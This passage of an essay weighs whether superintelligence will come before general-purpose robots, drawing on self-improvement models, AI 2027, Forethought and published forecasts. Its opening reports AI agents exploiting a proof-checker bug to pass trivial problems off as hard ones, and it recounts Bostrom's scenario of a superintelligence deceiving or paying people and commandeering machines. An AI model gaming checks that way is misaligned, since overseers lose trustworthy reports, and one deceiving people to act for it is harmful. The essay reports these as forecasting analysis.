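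Without reliable tests, a large group may also appear to improve when it is only getting better at cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott. Physical results are harder to fake, since a bridge with forged safety tests can still fall down. Checking a bridge takes inspectors and instruments, but not necessarily general-purpose robots.

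The fourth pathway is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms. AI can improve the code and hardware designs of its successors, it can produce data and tools for later systems, and groups of AIs can divide their work so efficiently that they free resources to grow further. Most of this happens on computers, but new hardware designs are useful only once manufactured.

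### When self-improvement speeds up

Recursive self-improvement could accelerate or gradually run out. Suppose a company keeps the same chips and lets AI do all its software research. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find.

Let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *I* the total research done so far. In suitable units,

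A = I^r and dI/dt = A

The number *r* is how many times efficiency doubles when total research doubles, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Years taken by each of the first five doublings | Time until software is 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 31 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 years |
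| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 | 2.8 years |

When *r* is 2, the formula produces infinitely many doublings within about 3.4 years. Real computers cannot do that, so progress would have to slow down before then. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows at what point it would slow.

According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, past algorithmic research suggests that *r* has a good chance of being above 1, though it could be below. The article reports a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. Allowing for limits on the process as well, he thought AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly as much as ten years' worth. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are a little over three years apart. Another jump of that size would be enormous, but the resulting AI might still not outperform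 a whole research field at virtually everything.

The formula probably makes self-improvement look too easy, because it leaves out the experiments that AI researchers have to run on a fixed number of chips. If experiments become the main limit, twice as many AI researchers will make much less than twice as much progress.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, it improves chip technology, and in the third, it helps produce more chips. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, and to automate chip production last.

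The order depends heavily on how many of these loops superintelligence requires. If better software is enough, superintelligence could arrive with hardly any change in the physical world. If it also requires better chip technology, existing factories and their human staff could make the new chips. The world would have to build factories on a huge scale only if superintelligence requires far more chips, and in that case general robots might arrive first. Even then, a shortage of robots would delay superintelligence but not prevent it, because people already build chip factories.

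### Who does the physical work in the meantime?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would not need a body to affect the world. It could take control of existing robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to do physical work for it, or earn money online and pay for services. He also described a scenario by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the system works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to companies that make them to order. Someone it has paid or deceived mixes the products, which assemble into tiny machines that can build more advanced ones. In this scenario, very capable machines arrive soon after superintelligence because the superintelligence invents them.

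Ordering the molecules is now the easy part, since the laboratories that made Claude's protein designs did so as ordinary commercial work. But Claude designed proteins to bind to a target, which is much simpler than designing a machine that builds other machines. A superintelligence would probably need many rounds of failed experiments before it could design such a machine, so Yudkowsky's scenario is least plausible if it has to happen quickly.

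Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a less dramatic account in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do by working online. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and might design its own. Millions of copies could work at 10 to 100 times human speed. In biology, the AI would run experiments through laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to do, as a professor does with graduate students. Amodei expected the physical world to slow this AI considerably at first, and he gave no date for general robots. One copy would fall between AGI and superintelligence, though millions working together might qualify as superintelligence.

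The main milestones in *AI 2027* are a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. It defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best human at every *cognitive* task. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues forecast each step without factoring in robots. They estimated how long people alone would take to make the necessary software improvements, then shortened that time to allow for AI's help.

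Physical work becomes important the following year. In the ending where the AI race continues, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones in 2028 and waive most regulations there. Displaced workers come for the high pay, and the superintelligence instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of building a factory. The first factories make robots, which help build better factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

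That last figure looks very optimistic. Manufacturers should ship about 82,000 humanoids in 2026. To make a million a month, they would have to double yearly output about seven times, which would take seven years at one doubling a year. *AI 2027* avoids this problem partly by having the superintelligence convert existing factories, as governments did with car plants in the Second World War, and partly by counting many kinds of robot. Even so, five months of production at that rate would equal all the industrial robots now in use.

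Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) makes a more general argument for the same order. It predicts that AI will automate mental work before physical work because mental work leaves more records to learn from, involves fewer real-world complications and, in key fields such as AI research, covers a narrower range of tasks. It also argues that robot technology improves more slowly than AI software. Playground's results since September 2026 weaken this last point, because robots' measured abilities have improved very fast. However, the time needed to manufacture robots has changed much less.

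Forethought divides physical growth into three stages. People do the work under AI direction, then robots build more robots, and finally machines on an atomic scale take over. The estimate for the first stage multiplies three gains:

- Better instructions make workers about twice as productive.
- Better management makes firms about three times as productive.
- People who used to do office work double the number of manual workers.

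Multiplying the three gains gives a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. A tenfold increase in physical output without any general robots would support a great deal of research and chip making. Forethought presents this as a rough estimate, and each gain could be much smaller.

Once robots can do all the work, Forethought expects their number to double in roughly a year at first. In one of its calculations, an ordinary manual worker earns $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as productively as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought then adds the cost of building new factories quickly and subtracts the cost of human planners, which gives a doubling time of about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

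| Source | When advanced robots arrive | Who does the physical work until then |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | After superintelligence, which designs them | People it pays, persuades or deceives, and machines it takes over |
| Amodei, 2024 | No date, though AI might design them | Scientists following its instructions, and existing equipment |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | In large numbers during 2028, the year after superintelligence | Workers it instructs through phones and glasses |
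| Forethought, 2025 | After the intelligence explosion begins | Workers under AI direction, with a growing share of robots |

All these accounts depend on people being able to do what the AI tells them. A plasterer can feel from the drag of a trowel when a wall is ready to smooth, but might find that feeling hard to explain. A superintelligence watching through a phone camera can't feel the drag, but it can hire an experienced plasterer who can. However, many of the displaced workers in *AI 2027* come from office jobs, as do the extra manual workers in Forethought's estimate. Good advice might shorten their training, but they would still need practice. Workers could also refuse to take part. These problems would delay the factories, but superintelligence would still come before general robots, because in these accounts the AI is already superintelligent when it starts hiring.

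### Would it count as superintelligent?

In Freethink's *Does AI need a “body” to become truly intelligent?*, Akshara Rai, a research scientist at Meta, says that AI systems without a body can never be truly intelligent, because understanding the world requires interacting with it and seeing the results. According to the article, other developers think a purely digital superintelligence may be possible.

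A superintelligence that directs people interacts with the world through them and sees the results. If it planned a hospital and the roof leaked, it would learn from the leak. A fair test would be to give it the same workers, money and site as a leading construction company and compare the hospitals. If its plans worked, its lack of hands would be no more of an objection than an architect's inability to lay bricks, but if they kept failing, critics would have good reason to deny that it was superintelligent.

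Critics could define superintelligence to include the ability to do physical work itself, such as laying bricks, but then general robots would come first only because of that definition.

### Do robots lack better brains or better bodies?

The gap between superintelligence and general robots might be short. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra leans towards the view that humanoid robots are not very useful yet because of their brains rather than their bodies, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful very quickly, since companies can copy it to every machine that can run it.

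This makes superintelligence a plausible source of general robots, but it also means the robots could come first, as the stage claim predicts. An ordinary AGI might write good enough control software before anyone builds a superintelligence. Language models that are better at coding already tend to be better at controlling robots. The longer it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, the more time AI has to solve robotics first.

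If the main obstacle to general robots is their bodies, superintelligence is more likely to come first. Designing, testing and manufacturing better hands and touch sensors takes longer than copying a program. Simulation can speed up only part of the work. Freethink reports that researchers at MIT gave a simulated cheetah robot 100 days of running experience in three hours. But Boyuan Chen of Duke University warns in the same article that simulators cannot model even a bouncing ball very well.

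General embodiment is a matter of ability, so the first few machines that could do most physical tasks would be enough to reach that stage. Making enough robots to meet demand could take much longer. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand would be nearly unlimited because billions of people do physical work, but at a million robots a month, factories would take 83 years to make a billion.

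### If both advance together

There may be no clear order. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes two bottlenecks that sceptics expect. A shortage of computing power could delay superintelligence, while regulations and the time needed to build factories could delay the automation of the economy. If only the second is serious, superintelligence comes first. If both are, AI becomes a little more intelligent, automates a little more of the economy, including some chip production, and uses the extra chips to become a little more intelligent again. This cycle could continue for decades.

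On this view, robots and AI research help each other throughout. An improved model controls robots better, and the robots then build part of the data centre that trains the next model. Neither stage has to be complete before the other can progress. Robots might then be one of several causes of superintelligence, and its date might depend mostly on which tasks the definition includes.

*AI 2027* disputes the first bottleneck, arguing that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. According to Astral Codex Ten, about half of AI's growth since 2020 has come from better algorithms. This supports the objection, although researchers found those algorithms while their supply of chips was growing fast.

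Governments could also change the order by slowing AI down. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, which recommends, but does not predict, that the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this plan, the economy roughly doubles every year before superintelligence arrives, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. An economy could hardly keep that up without very capable robots. The three stages would then arrive in the order given by the stage claim, but this would be because governments agreed to delay superintelligence, not because superintelligence needed to learn anything from robots.

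### How the *AI 2027* forecast has changed

*AI 2027* was always on the fast side of what its writers expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that the writers' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035 when *AI 2027* came out. They have revised their forecasts several times since.

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By their definition, an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using an automated coder. The group's August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the forecasts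 slightly.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, an acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow development, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

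METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other evidence, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it is near the bottom of that range, the case for the new dates is much weaker. The forecast is also about office work and AI research, so even if it is right, we can't infer from it when robots will become capable.

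### Forecasts with and without physical tasks

Forecasts of AGI often leave out physical work, which makes them hard to compare with forecasts that include it. The forecasting website Metaculus has one question of each kind. The one that doesn't involve a robot, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023), requires a single system that can pass a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and learn an old video game.

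The harder question also covers a single system. A copy of it on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a two-hour conversation test in which judges can send text, images and audio to try to expose the machine. The original question also requires the system to be able to assemble a complicated model car when connected to suitable hardware and given ordinary instructions. This takes dexterity, but a robot could do it and still be unable to care for a patient or repair a roof.

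In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the easier system in August 2027 and the harder one in October 2033, according to the page for Barnett's (2020) question. The model car task probably explains some of the six-year gap, but not all of it, because the harder question also has tougher tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. By early December 2026, the estimate for the harder system on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved about three and a half years earlier, to 15 April 2030.

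The longest forecast excludes all physical work. In April and May, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

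| Forecast | Includes physical tasks? | Date | When forecasters made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | August 2027 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes, a model car | April 2030 | December 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues, all white-collar work | No | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | No | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
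| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | No | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. Under that assumption, the chance that it arrives by 2065 is 75 percent, according to the expert figures. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only in about 2057. These last two estimates are approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

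Taken together, the forecasts oddly suggest that a machine could pass a robotics test in 2030 but that AI could not do office work well until the 2050s. They differ because the institute sets a much higher standard for mental work and asked different people, some of them several months before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Physical tasks are therefore only one reason, and possibly a small one, why AGI dates vary so much.

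The panel's dates may also be too late. It expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take people about three and a half hours, with 80 percent success. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

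None of these forecasts gives dates for both superintelligence and general robots, so the closest comparison combines forecasts from different people. Lifland and colleagues think AI may automate all white-collar work before 2028, while Tan expects robots in daily life no earlier than about 2031. If both are right, AI would have at least three years to improve itself before such robots became common. But white-collar work includes robotics research, so AI that could do all of it might also make robots common sooner than Tan expects.
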